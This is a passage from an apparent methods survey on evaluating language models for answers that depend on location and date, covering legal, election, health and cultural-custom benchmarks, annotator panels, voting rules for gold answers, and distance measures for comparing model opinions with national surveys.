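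A question stayed in the benchmark only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answer and cited matching law without seeing the expected answer. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each question.

In the first task, the question names one jurisdiction. In the second, the model must pick the option that gives the right outcome for all three jurisdictions. In the third, it must match each jurisdiction to its outcome. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and a citation score, which combines how many of the cited authorities were correct with how many of the correct authorities the model cited.

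| Model | One place named | Right set of three | Each outcome matched to its place | Citation score, one place named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the rules but have difficulty matching them to the right legal system. The benchmark excluded questions on which three leading models disagreed. This raises scores, so they may overstate how well models have learned the rules.

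GPT-5.6's matching scores are also odd. It got about half of the outcomes right in each jurisdiction and all three right 43.7 per cent of the time. If these figures cover the same questions, it got all three wrong in at least 42 per cent of them. A model that swaps two jurisdictions' rules will usually still get the third right. Missing answers or answers in the wrong format would explain these scores better, particularly as questions were included only if GPT-5.5 answered them correctly. Llama's scores (42 per cent for China, 78 for California and 66 for Germany) look more like real confusion. Testers can copy the method with some confidence, but they would need to read the replies before concluding that GPT-5.6 mixes up jurisdictions.

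### What an outdated answer costs

Gold answers can become outdated without anyone noticing. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half of them, and 67 per cent of those by the Supreme Court, cite law that has since changed. It also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Only ten give a date for every question, nine record which version of a statute the answer relies on, and none grades models on using the right version.

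An earlier benchmark, NitiBench, used the text of Thai statutes from 2024. Two years later, 2.3 per cent of the citations in its main part no longer matched the current text, including the section on the minimum age for marriage. Even a small share of outdated answers can put the wrong model ahead. If the correct answers to 23 of 1,000 questions had changed, a model that answered every question correctly under today's law would score 97.7 per cent, while one that answered according to the law of two years ago would score 100.

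NitiBench+ has 1,670 questions based on court decisions. Each comes with the law as it stood on the day of the decision and as it stands now. In one case from 2014, the Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not claim her dead sister's lump sum from the Social Security Fund, because the law didn't list siblings as heirs. Lawmakers added them in 2015. A model given the current text answered that she could claim it.

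The researchers gave 13 open-weight models the correct sections of law in both the earlier and current versions. Three model judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the marking scheme of the Thai bar exam. On average, models scored 0.25 points lower with the current text when lawmakers had amended the law, and 0.79 lower when they had repealed it. Where the law hadn't changed, the difference was 0.01. Among the amended laws, scores fell by an average of 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, but didn't fall on the 331 where only the wording had changed. Checking whether the model cited the right section didn't detect the problem, because an amendment usually leaves the section number unchanged.

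These losses are small partly because the marking scheme gives credit for reasoning. With the right version of the law, models agreed with the court's verdict only 1.6 percentage points more often on amended law and 4.5 points more often on repealed law. An everyday question about an age limit or a deadline requires little reasoning that could earn credit, so a change in the rule usually makes the whole answer wrong. The mistakes also differ, because models in the experiment applied new law to old cases, while a chatbot user is more likely to get old law for a new problem.

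Search recovers only some of the loss. When the models had to look up the law themselves, limiting the search to law in force on the right date raised scores by 0.11 points for amended law and 0.47 for repealed law, but models that rarely searched did not improve.

Testers running an everyday benchmark should keep old versions of each record and store the date of every reply. They can then grade each reply against the rule that applied when the model wrote it. If a record has passed its expiry date and nobody has checked it, testers should leave the question out of the score.

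### Voting rules that vary by state and expire

States set many American voting rules and change them between elections, so the correct answer can depend on both the state and the date. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. They asked each model 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 responses. For each state, 15 questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, and five contained a false or misleading claim about elections.

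Before grading, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each of the ordinary questions, including deadlines, exceptions and expected changes. Seven analysts then labelled the replies with help from a language model. They counted a reply as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. Writers of gold records can use the same test to decide which exceptions a reply must mention.

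One of the Arizona questions shows why the record needs an end date. It asks how voters can correct a mail ballot when officials can't verify the signature.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Arizona |
| Rule | Voters have five calendar days after Election Day to correct the problem |
| Valid for | The 2024–2026 election cycles |
| Source | House Bill 2785 |
| Earlier rule | Five business days, in elections that included a federal office |
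| When it expires | Check whether lawmakers have extended it; if not, the earlier rule may apply again |

Election Day in 2026 was 3 November, so the deadline was 8 November. The old deadline of five business days would have fallen on 10 November, two days too late. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline in at least one language. If the temporary rule lapses, the old deadline could become correct again, which is another reason to keep old versions.

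Across the ordinary questions in English, 71 per cent of replies were accurate and complete, 16 per cent were incomplete, and 12 per cent were outdated or otherwise wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent accurate and complete, followed by Gemini with 84 per cent. The other four (Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark) scored between 61 and 66 per cent.

In Spanish, only 55 per cent of replies were accurate and complete, and 18 per cent were outdated or wrong. If the gold answer had been a single fact, the incomplete replies would have counted as correct, and the gap between the languages would have shrunk from 16 points to about 6. The main loss for Spanish-speaking voters was information about conditions and exceptions.

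The wording of the question also affected whether models mentioned an exception. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the question was about the digits, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. A test that asks about each rule directly will therefore overestimate how often users hear about it.

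de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes and legal disputes, so their error rates are probably higher than the national ones. They asked each question once, in June, and reached five of the models through developer interfaces instead of the consumer apps. They also named the state or set the location to it. The errors therefore show gaps in what models know or can find, and say little about the wrong-country defaults that Wang and Suresh measured.

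A second test, closer to the election, covered seven chatbots and AI search tools. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the consultancy Dewey Digital ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of such faulty answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

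NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Testers can avoid such disputes by running at least a sample of questions in the product people use.

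Anthropic found that two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 per cent of the time when asked about the midterms. Searching helps, since only a third of replies without citations were complete in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study. But all six models in that study had web search switched on, and the old Arizona deadline still appeared. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now uses voting rules from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with election officials and monitors changes, so the model has a maintained set of gold records. Testers who take their own answers from the same supplier should check a sample independently, or they will miss its mistakes.

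### When the answer depends on facts the user hasn't given

A record with conditions also shows which details a model may need from the user. A person who wants to know how much notice a landlord must give may have to say how long they have rented their home and what kind of contract they signed, as well as where they live.

In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models gather such facts before giving legal advice. They turned 264 Chinese and 197 American court cases into simulated consultations. For each case, legal experts wrote two versions of the facts, one as the client believed them and one as the court found them. On average, the two sides disputed about two thirds of the facts. The model under test interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. A panel of model judges scored the interview and memo against the experts' criteria.

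GPT-5.5, which ranked first of 26 models, covered 84 per cent of the facts but met only 58 per cent of the criteria for necessary follow-up questions. Its overall score for legal reasoning was 0.56 out of 1. GLM-5.1 covered 77 per cent of the facts and met 36 per cent of the question criteria. A client who talks freely can supply most of the facts even if the model does not ask for the ones that decide the case. Models also did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk.

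Models that gathered information better also reasoned better, with a correlation of 0.94, although this may only mean that strong models are good at both. Each case belongs to one legal system, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would change its questions if the client lived elsewhere. Testers could find out by giving the same story to simulated clients in two countries. In an unfair dismissal case, for example, the length of employment is often decisive in Britain but matters much less in most American states, where employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason.

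A gold record can support this kind of test if it marks each condition as something to ask about or something to mention. When one condition decides the answer, the model should ask about it. If there are several conditions and most people meet them, the model can answer and list them briefly.

### Health advice and national guidelines

Some health questions are about plain facts of local services. For example, pharmacists in the United Kingdom can sell some low-dose codeine painkillers without a prescription, but in Australia people need one. The record for such an answer is much like the one for the drinking age, with the medicines regulator as its source. The answer can also expire, as "The NHS doesn't routinely vaccinate children against chickenpox" did in January 2026.

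Advice is harder to check, because there may be many good replies and no official wording to compare them with. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors who had between them practised in 60 countries wrote criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks which ones a reply meets. The score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

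About a fifth of the conversations (1,097) concern what OpenAI calls global health, meaning differences in resources, common diseases and medical practice between places. Doctors sorted cases by whether the local setting matters and, if so, whether the conversation makes it clear. When the setting matters, the model should adapt its reply to it if it is clear, and otherwise ask about it or explain how the answer depends on it. For a question about fever after a trip, for example, criteria could reward recommending a malaria test if the person had been in Ghana, and penalise recommending a scan that a rural clinic is unlikely to have.

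Scoring answers against criteria written by doctors suits advice better than comparing them with a single correct answer, but the criteria depend on the doctors' local knowledge. DistressBench, whose criteria reward giving the American crisis line, shows how one country's services can become part of a general standard. A doctor who has practised in Ghana should write any criterion about care there, and a second local doctor should check it. HealthBench's overall score combines local fit with medical accuracy, tone and much else, so testers interested in location need to report scores on the relevant criteria separately.

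National guidelines sometimes disagree. A clinic reading of 134/84 counts as high blood pressure under the main American guideline, which sets the threshold at 130/80, but not under the British one, which sets it at 140/90. A US expert panel recommends that women have a mammogram every two years from age 40, while the NHS in England invites them every three years from about 50.

The gold answer depends on whether the question is about a service or calls for a judgement. "Will the NHS invite me for a mammogram at 42?" is about a service, and the answer is normally no. "Should I have one?" calls for a judgement on which experts differ. One reason to follow the national guideline is that the user's own doctor will probably follow it, and another is that it reflects local costs and risks. But a guideline may be old, or may reflect what a country can afford more than what is best for the patient.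 A sensible gold answer to the second question gives the local recommendation first and adds that some other countries start screening earlier. It should also require the reply to mention personal risk, because a strong family history can change the advice wherever the user lives.

Where a country has no guideline of its own, testers can use one from the World Health Organization and record that they did so. They shouldn't fill the gap with American advice just because it is easiest to find.

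### Law as written and law as enforced

Official texts don't always describe what happens in practice. The speed limit on many English streets is 30 miles per hour, but police guidance suggests that officers usually take action from 35. The gold answer to "What's the speed limit?" is 30, but "Will I get a fine for doing 33?" is about enforcement, so a good answer is that a fine is unlikely but possible.

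Court rulings sometimes change the effect of a law's text. Pennsylvania tells voters to date the envelope of a mail ballot, but a 2025 ruling established that officials can't reject an otherwise valid ballot because the date is missing or wrong. All six models in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study gave the outdated answer in at least one language. The gold answer should follow the ruling, since it is part of the law, and the record should cite both the ruling and the text.

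The correct answer is harder to establish when a law stays in force but officials choose not to apply it. Until 2022, Singapore had a law against sex between men that the government said it wouldn't actively enforce. A good record for that period includes both the law and the enforcement policy, each with its own source. Stating only that sex between men was illegal would have been accurate but would have exaggerated the risk of prosecution, and mentioning only the lack of enforcement would have hidden that the policy could change. Evidence of enforcement should come from published policy or prosecution figures, because residents may know only how the police treat people like themselves.

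Lawyers who practise in each location should say what the law is, and people who know the enforcement record there should say how officials apply it. The test's designers, not the individual graders, should decide whether a question asks about the law or its enforcement. The safest default is to use the law as written as the required answer and record enforcement in a separate field. Enforcement becomes the required answer only when the question asks what will happen in practice.

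## Establishing the correct answer for customs and everyday life

Because no authority sets customs, the gold answers have to come from people who know the place. Testers must decide whom to ask, which answers mean the same thing, and how many people must agree before an answer counts as correct. Three benchmarks on everyday customs, BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd, differ in these choices.

### Short answers from residents

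In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected answers about daily life in 16 countries and regions. At least two people from each place suggested questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that applied to only one country. This left 500 questions to ask everywhere, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", with each country's name replacing "your country".

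Five people then answered each question for each place. They had to be native speakers who had spent more than half their lives there, though the researchers couldn't fully meet this condition for North Korea. Each person gave up to three short answers. If someone didn't know, the researchers asked someone else, stopping when they had five valid responses or more than five people had said they didn't know.

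One or two people from each country removed answers that misread the question. They also merged different wordings of the same answer, such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and counted the votes for each answer. On average, the most common answer had 3.16 votes out of five.

In the short-answer version, a model's reply is correct if it matches an answer from any one of the five residents. In the multiple-choice version, only the answer with the most votes is correct, so an answer that only one resident gave can't be the right option. The wrong options are answers that people gave for other countries.

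In 2024, the 16 models averaged 79 per cent on US questions in English and 12 per cent on Ethiopian questions in Amharic. GPT-4, the best of them, sometimes answered for the wrong place even though the question named the right one. When asked about North Korea, it often described life in South Korea. It also answered many questions about food in West Java with seblak, one of the region's most famous dishes, regardless of what was asked.

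### What newer systems score

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairings of language and place and ran a competition on it. They recruited at least five local people for each new pairing. They report results on the new questions separately, because some models may have been trained on the original ones, which have been public since 2024. Two teams got perfect scores on the original questions about China.

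On the new questions, the best team got 59.5 per cent of the short answers right. Its system supplied GPT-5.2 with documents about each region, yet GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction scored the same. The best multiple-choice system got 94.8 per cent right. The table shows how much GPT-4.1's score depends on the format and the language.

| Place | Short answers, local language (%) | Short answers, English (%) | Multiple choice, English (%) |
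|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Japan | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |

Choosing an answer is easier than producing one, but the short-answer scores are also too low. A program compares the words of each reply with the residents' answers, and it misses some correct replies. When one team had people regrade its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. A correct reply can also be marked wrong because none of the five residents mentioned it. The best system's score of 59.5 per cent therefore understates how often it was right about daily life.

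### Questions that residents write and vote on

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had people from 45 countries and regions write and answer the questions in *CulturalBench*. Each writer described a custom from experience, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. A model turned the description into a question with four options, and the writer revised the question to make it harder for another model to answer.

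The researchers then recruited five people for each region through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each had to have the right nationality and have lived mainly in the region before age 18. They could select as many of the four options as they liked, say that none was correct, or say that they didn't know. An option became a gold answer if at least four of the five selected it. Nobody had to merge answers, because the options were fixed.

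Of more than 3,000 questions, 1,696 had an option that passed this test. The researchers used them in two formats. In the easy one, the model picks one of the four options. In the hard one, it judges each option true or false and has to get all four right. OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, scored 89.6 per cent on the easy format and about 61 per cent on the hard one. People scored 92.4 per cent on both, which is high partly because the benchmark kept only questions on which people agreed. o1 is now an old model, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but the gap between formats still matters for test design.

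Part of the gap comes from guessing. Chiu and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the question and chose the option most closely associated with the country's name. It scored 40.4 per cent on the easy format, where random guessing scores 25. A model can pick chopsticks for China in the same way, even if it has no information about how people there eat.

### Questions with several correct answers

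A question can also have more than one correct answer. Chinese people usually use chopsticks, for example, but "spoon" can be right too when the question is which utensils they usually use. Chiu and colleagues found 142 questions on which at least four of five people accepted more than one option. On the hard format, models averaged 49.6 per cent on questions with one correct answer and 20.9 per cent on those with several. The gap was 45.5 points for o1 and 6.1 points for people.

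With 142 questions, a single model's score of 21 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance can't explain a gap this large. Chiu and colleagues think that models choose the most typical answer and reject the others. The word "usually" may add to the problem, since a model could take it to mean "most often" and reject "spoon", but most of the residents didn't read it that way.

Testers can avoid this ambiguity by asking for either "the most common" answer or "some common" ones. For an ordinary question, a reply that names any accepted answer should pass.

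### Judging behaviour against a written norm

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) started from the Cultural Atlas instead of a panel. The Atlas is an Australian website that explains other countries' customs to Australians. Its writers interviewed people from each community and had community experts, religious leaders and academics check the results. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo turn the site's etiquette rules for 75 countries into 2,633 short stories that don't name the country.

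In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's house to show that he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this is acceptable, and the gold answer for Egypt is no, because the Atlas advises guests there to leave a little food. The researchers asked about each story with three different kinds of context: the rule itself, the country plus a general value such as appreciation of the host's effort, or only the country.

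There were no residents' answers to merge. GPT-4 checked that the stories matched the rules, and three workers from the United States, Mexico or India reviewed each of 300 examples. On average, they approved 84.2 per cent of the links between the source, rule, story and label, with a kappa of 0.56. These checks show that the stories mostly follow the Atlas, but they didn't test whether people in the 75 countries follow the rules. The only test with local people used three graduate students from each of India, China and South Korea, who judged 12 stories about their own country. Their majority answers matched 91.6 per cent of the gold answers. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 36 stories.

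GPT-4 got 87.6 per cent right when given the rule, although it may have had an advantage because a version of it wrote the stories. When given only the country's name, the best models got 51 to 56 per cent. *CultureForest* (2026) also tests reasoning from cultural norms, but with newer models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 92 to 96 per cent on its easy questions but only 51 to 57 per cent on its medium and hard ones.

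Some of the errors models make on NormAd may come from its labels. In a story about Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The gold answer is "neutral", because the rule supplied with the story is about complimenting the food. A model that says "yes, that's acceptable" is marked wrong, though few users would object to the advice. Five of the best models averaged 42 per cent accuracy on neutral stories even when given the rule.

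### Ten votes on breakfast

Suppose testers ask ten residents of Valencia what people there usually have for breakfast, and four say cereal, three say toast with tomato and olive oil, two say toast with butter and jam, and one says a croissant. A model answers "cereal" to the same question.

| Scoring rule | Score if the two kinds of toast are merged | Score if they are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: only the answer with the most votes counts | 0 | 1 |
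| Any accepted answer: one resident's vote is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Vote-weighted credit: the share of residents who gave the answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Cereal wins with four votes if testers count the two kinds of toast separately, but if they merge them, toast gets five and cereal scores nothing under majority vote. Ousidhoum and colleagues told annotators to merge spelling variants and plurals but to keep broad and narrow answers apart, such as "fruit" and "mango". Under that rule, the two kinds of toast would probably stay separate. Either choice is defensible, but testers should make it before they see which answer it favours.

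Under CulturalBench's rule, the question wouldn't be in the test at all, because no answer has the support of eight residents out of ten.

In this case, vote-weighted credit doesn't depend on whether the testers merge the toast answers, but no single answer can get full marks, since even "toast" scores only 0.5. Dividing by the votes for the top answer fixes this and gives cereal 0.8, but the score then depends on merging again, because cereal gets 1 if the toast answers are kept separate.

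If any resident's answer counts as correct, "a croissant" gets full marks even though only one resident gave it, and a model can pass by listing every breakfast food it knows. For a user who wants to know what is normal, a good compromise is to accept any answer that at least two of the ten residents gave and to grade only the first two foods in the reply. "Cereal" and either kind of toast would then pass, and "a croissant" would fail.

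### Whom to ask

Many people who no longer live in a place can still qualify as annotators for it. BLEnD requires annotators to have spent more than half their lives in the country, so a 40-year-old who left Algeria 15 years ago would qualify. CulturalBench's rule would accept a 60-year-old who emigrated at 18. Emigrants are easier to recruit and often good at noticing what outsiders would find strange, so they are useful for suggesting questions. But they may describe the country as it was when they left, so current residents should vote on the answers, especially about things that change quickly, such as how people pay in shops or what children eat at school.

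Residents of the same place also differ from one another. People who do paid surveys online have a computer or phone and some spare time, and may be younger and better educated than their neighbours. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their five annotators sometimes came from the same part of a country, and that most of the language experts who built the benchmark were academics with good English. If a panel like that is asked what people take to work for lunch, its answer may describe what office workers eat and leave out builders and farm workers.

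Agreement among annotators doesn't protect against this. Suppose half of a country's people live in cities, where 80 per cent eat cereal for breakfast, and half live in the countryside, where 30 per cent do. If all five annotators live in cities, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least four will say cereal, which would meet CulturalBench's threshold. The benchmark would then record cereal as the country's breakfast, although only 55 per cent of the population eats it.

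A small panel can't represent every group, but testers can set a few quotas. In a panel of ten, for example, they could include no more than four people from the largest city, at least three people over 50 and at least three without a degree. They should publish the panel's makeup with the votes. If the answers differ by location, age or education, testers need to specify in the question whose habits it is about.

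### How many people are enough

A panel of five residents is enough to establish the answer when nearly everyone agrees, but it is unreliable when residents are divided. If 60 per cent of residents would give one answer and 40 per cent another, the chance that most of a random panel of five will give the less common answer is 32 per cent. That chance falls to about 15 per cent with 25 people and 2 per cent with 101.

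The number of residents surveyed also matters when testers accept any answer a resident gives. If each resident gives one answer, a survey of five people has a 33 per cent chance of missing an answer that a fifth of all residents would give. The chance falls to 11 per cent with ten people and about 0.1 per cent with 30.

But asking 30 people all 500 of BLEnD's questions would mean collecting 15,000 sets of answers for each country. Testers can collect fewer by asking five people first and asking 25 more only if those five disagree. If residents are split 60–40 on a question, five chosen at random would all agree only about 9 per cent of the time, so testers would rarely miss the split.

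Online recruitment platforms may not have 30 people from some places. Chiu and colleagues found fewer than 30 active participants from Bangladesh on Prolific. Ousidhoum and colleagues instead recruited people directly for low-resource languages, which have little text online.

### Whether disagreement is error or variety

When one person in five gives a different answer, they may have misread the question or may live differently from the others. Removing the answer is right if it was a mistake, but otherwise makes the benchmark worse. For example, "noodles" is clearly a mistake as an answer to a question about fruit, but "seven o'clock" and "nine o'clock" could both be true answers to a question about dinner.

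Testers can often find out whether an unusual answer is valid by showing each annotator the others' answers, without names, and asking which would be normal where that person lives. If most people accept an answer such as "seven o'clock" once they see it, it belongs in the gold record, but if even the person who wrote it withdraws it, it was a mistake. It also helps to ask people separately what they do and what most people around them do, because someone with unusual habits may know that they are unusual.

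Sometimes disagreement shows that the locale is too large. When Chiu and colleagues noticed that many British annotators answered "I don't know" to questions about Welsh customs, they sent the questions to people living in Wales for a second vote. The annotators in England weren't wrong to say they didn't know, but their answers weren't evidence against the customs.

Dropping every question without strong agreement is simpler, but it changes what the benchmark measures. CulturalBench lost over 40 per cent of its questions this way. Some were probably bad questions, but others may have been about habits that vary. The average top answer in BLEnD, with about three votes out of five, would not have met the same agreement requirement, though the comparison is rough because people agree more easily when they choose from four options than when they write their own answers. A model that treats every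 country as uniform will do better on the remaining questions than it would with real users.

### The trouble with multiple choice

A fixed set of options can also affect models' answers. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, compared forced choices with freer replies, using questions from the World Values Survey and a well-known set of measures of national culture. Answers matched the target cultures better when the models didn't have to choose an option, and reordering the options changed some models' answers. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also found significant limitations in survey-based tests of whether models match a culture, and called for systematic checks of how stable the results are.

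These studies concern values more than facts about daily life, so they don't show that BLEnD's multiple-choice scores are wrong. But the order of the options matters for customs too. *Whose Norms?* (2026) put the answer that fitted the culture first in one version of each question and second in another. Several models chose that answer noticeably more often in one position than in the other. Testers should ask each question several times with the options in different orders and report how often the model's answer changes.

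Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, point out that writing an answer to an open question is harder than choosing one from a list, because there are many more possible answers. A poor result on open questions may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task instead of a bias against the culture. Asking the same questions in both formats helps to separate these two explanations. If a model picks the Moroccan answer from a list but writes a French one when there is no list, it has probably learned the custom but fails to produce it.

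### The objection that culture is not trivia

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that better voting rules wouldn't solve the main problem, because people create culture as they deal with one another and a list of facts can't capture it. They describe an exchange between two Latina pupils at an American high school who belong to rival gangs. One speaks to the other in Spanish and is told not to, because her Spanish isn't good enough. A benchmark might record that Mexican American teenagers often speak Spanish to each other, but that wouldn't explain why speaking it here was a claim to be properly Mexican, or why the other girl rejected the claim.

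They also argue that what people write about cultures consists mostly of stereotypes, because people comment on what they find distinctive. Many Americans know that Midwesterners call fizzy drinks "pop", and they can go on believing it after Midwesterners have stopped. This criticism applies most strongly to benchmarks that draw on online discussion. It applies partly to NormAd, whose source explains foreign customs to Australians, and to CulturalBench, whose writers looked for customs that a model would get wrong. It applies less to BLEnD's questions about school snacks and bedtimes, which residents answer from their own lives, though they may still give the answer they think a foreigner expects.

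Researchers admit many of these problems. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Forty per cent reported covering too few cultures, 28 per cent reported categories too coarse to show differences within a group, and 12 per cent reported data that couldn't keep up with change.

The best defence of narrow questions is that other people can check and repeat them. If a benchmark gives nine o'clock as the usual time for dinner in Valencia, anyone who doubts it can ask 30 people there and publish their answers. It is much harder to check a grader's opinion that a model showed cultural understanding in a long conversation. However culture is defined, a model that gets dinner times wrong will also give bad advice to someone booking a restaurant.

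Zhou and colleagues accept part of this. They suggest that much of the work in this field should aim for localisation, which means adapting a particular product to particular users, and leave general cultural competence as a more distant goal. Developers then have to say who the users are and what the product should do for them. A recipe app may need information about which ingredients people can substitute, while for a health chatbot, how well users understand medical language may matter more than their nationality. Testers can choose narrow questions that suit the product and repeat some of them with residents each year to see which answers have changed.

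## Using a distribution of answers as the reference

For questions of opinion, such as how far to trust the courts, the reference is the distribution of residents' answers instead of a single gold answer. Vote-weighted credit does the same on a small scale for questions about breakfast, but a panel of ten is too small to show whether 60 or 70 per cent of a country holds an opinion.

### Where the reference comes from

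The usual source is the World Values Survey, whose researchers have asked people about politics, religion, family and work in seven waves since 1981. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), the latest wave covers 66 countries, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Translators put the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 per cent of a country's people speak as their first language. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs similar international surveys on politics, technology, religion and the media.

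Official statistics are better for questions about what people do, such as how they travel to work or how many children they have. If nobody has asked the question, or opinion has probably changed since the last survey, testers need a new poll. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Any weakness in the survey also weakens the test. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) points out that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and that Western assumptions shape its questions. People may also give an interviewer the respectable answer or, in a dictatorship, the safe one. Researchers usually drop refusals and "don't know" answers before they calculate percentages. If a third of residents wouldn't say whether they trust the government, the reference describes only the other two thirds, so testers should also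 publish the share who didn't answer.

### GlobalOpinionQA

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method of comparing models with national surveys in many countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey. They asked one Anthropic model these questions and recorded the probability it gave to each option. For each country, they measured how similar these probabilities were to the shares of residents who chose each option, then averaged the similarity over the questions.

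With the questions as originally written, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also much more one-sided than people's answers. On a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the surveys, 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of people in Turkey and 83 per cent of people in Russia chose it.

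When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers moved towards those of people in that country but sometimes overshot. About 31 per cent of Russians surveyed said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, but the model, asked to answer as a Russian would, gave that answer a probability of 74 per cent. It explained that Russians hold traditional family values, a stereotype that most Russians in the survey didn't fit. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

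The model is long out of date, but later researchers have kept the basic design. They have changed how they measure the distance between two distributions and how they get a distribution from a model.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's people agree with a statement, 30 per cent are neutral and 10 per cent disagree. Of a model's answers, 90 per cent agree, 10 per cent are neutral and none disagree.

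Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. Here the differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.3. This means 30 per cent of the model's answers would have to change to match the country's shares.

Earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, takes into account how far each answer has to move. To turn 90/10/0 into 60/30/10, 20 per cent of the answers must move one step, from "agree" to "neutral", and 10 per cent must move two steps, to "disagree". The total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. Researchers often divide the total by the largest possible distance, here two steps, to get a value between 0 and 1, which in this example is 0.2.

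Two more invented models show why the order matters.

| | Agree / neutral / disagree (%) | Total variation distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 / 10 / 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 30 / 60 / 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 30 / 30 / 40 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Model B shifts half of the country's supporters to neutral, while Model C shifts them to opposed. Total variation distance treats these errors as equal because it ignores the order of the answers, as does Jensen-Shannon distance, the measure Durmus and colleagues used. Earth mover's distance is therefore the better choice for ordered answers. It assumes that every step is the same size, although the step from "agree" to "disagree" may mean more than the one from "strongly agree" to "agree". For answers with no order, such as which of five problems is the most serious, total variation distance is the right choice.

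Many studies subtract the scaled earth mover's distance from 1 and call the result alignment. Model A would score 0.8, only slightly above the 0.75 scored by a model that gave every option an equal share, whatever the question. Testers should publish the score of a simple baseline like this next to the model's.

### Getting a distribution from a model

A survey may have a thousand respondents, but a model usually gives one answer at a time. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three common ways to get a distribution from a model.

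Testers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on as the next token (piece of text). This takes only one query per question, but many companies don't reveal the probabilities. Testers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, which works with any model and is closest to what a group of users would see. Or they can ask the model for the percentages directly, for example "agree 60, neutral 30, disagree 10".

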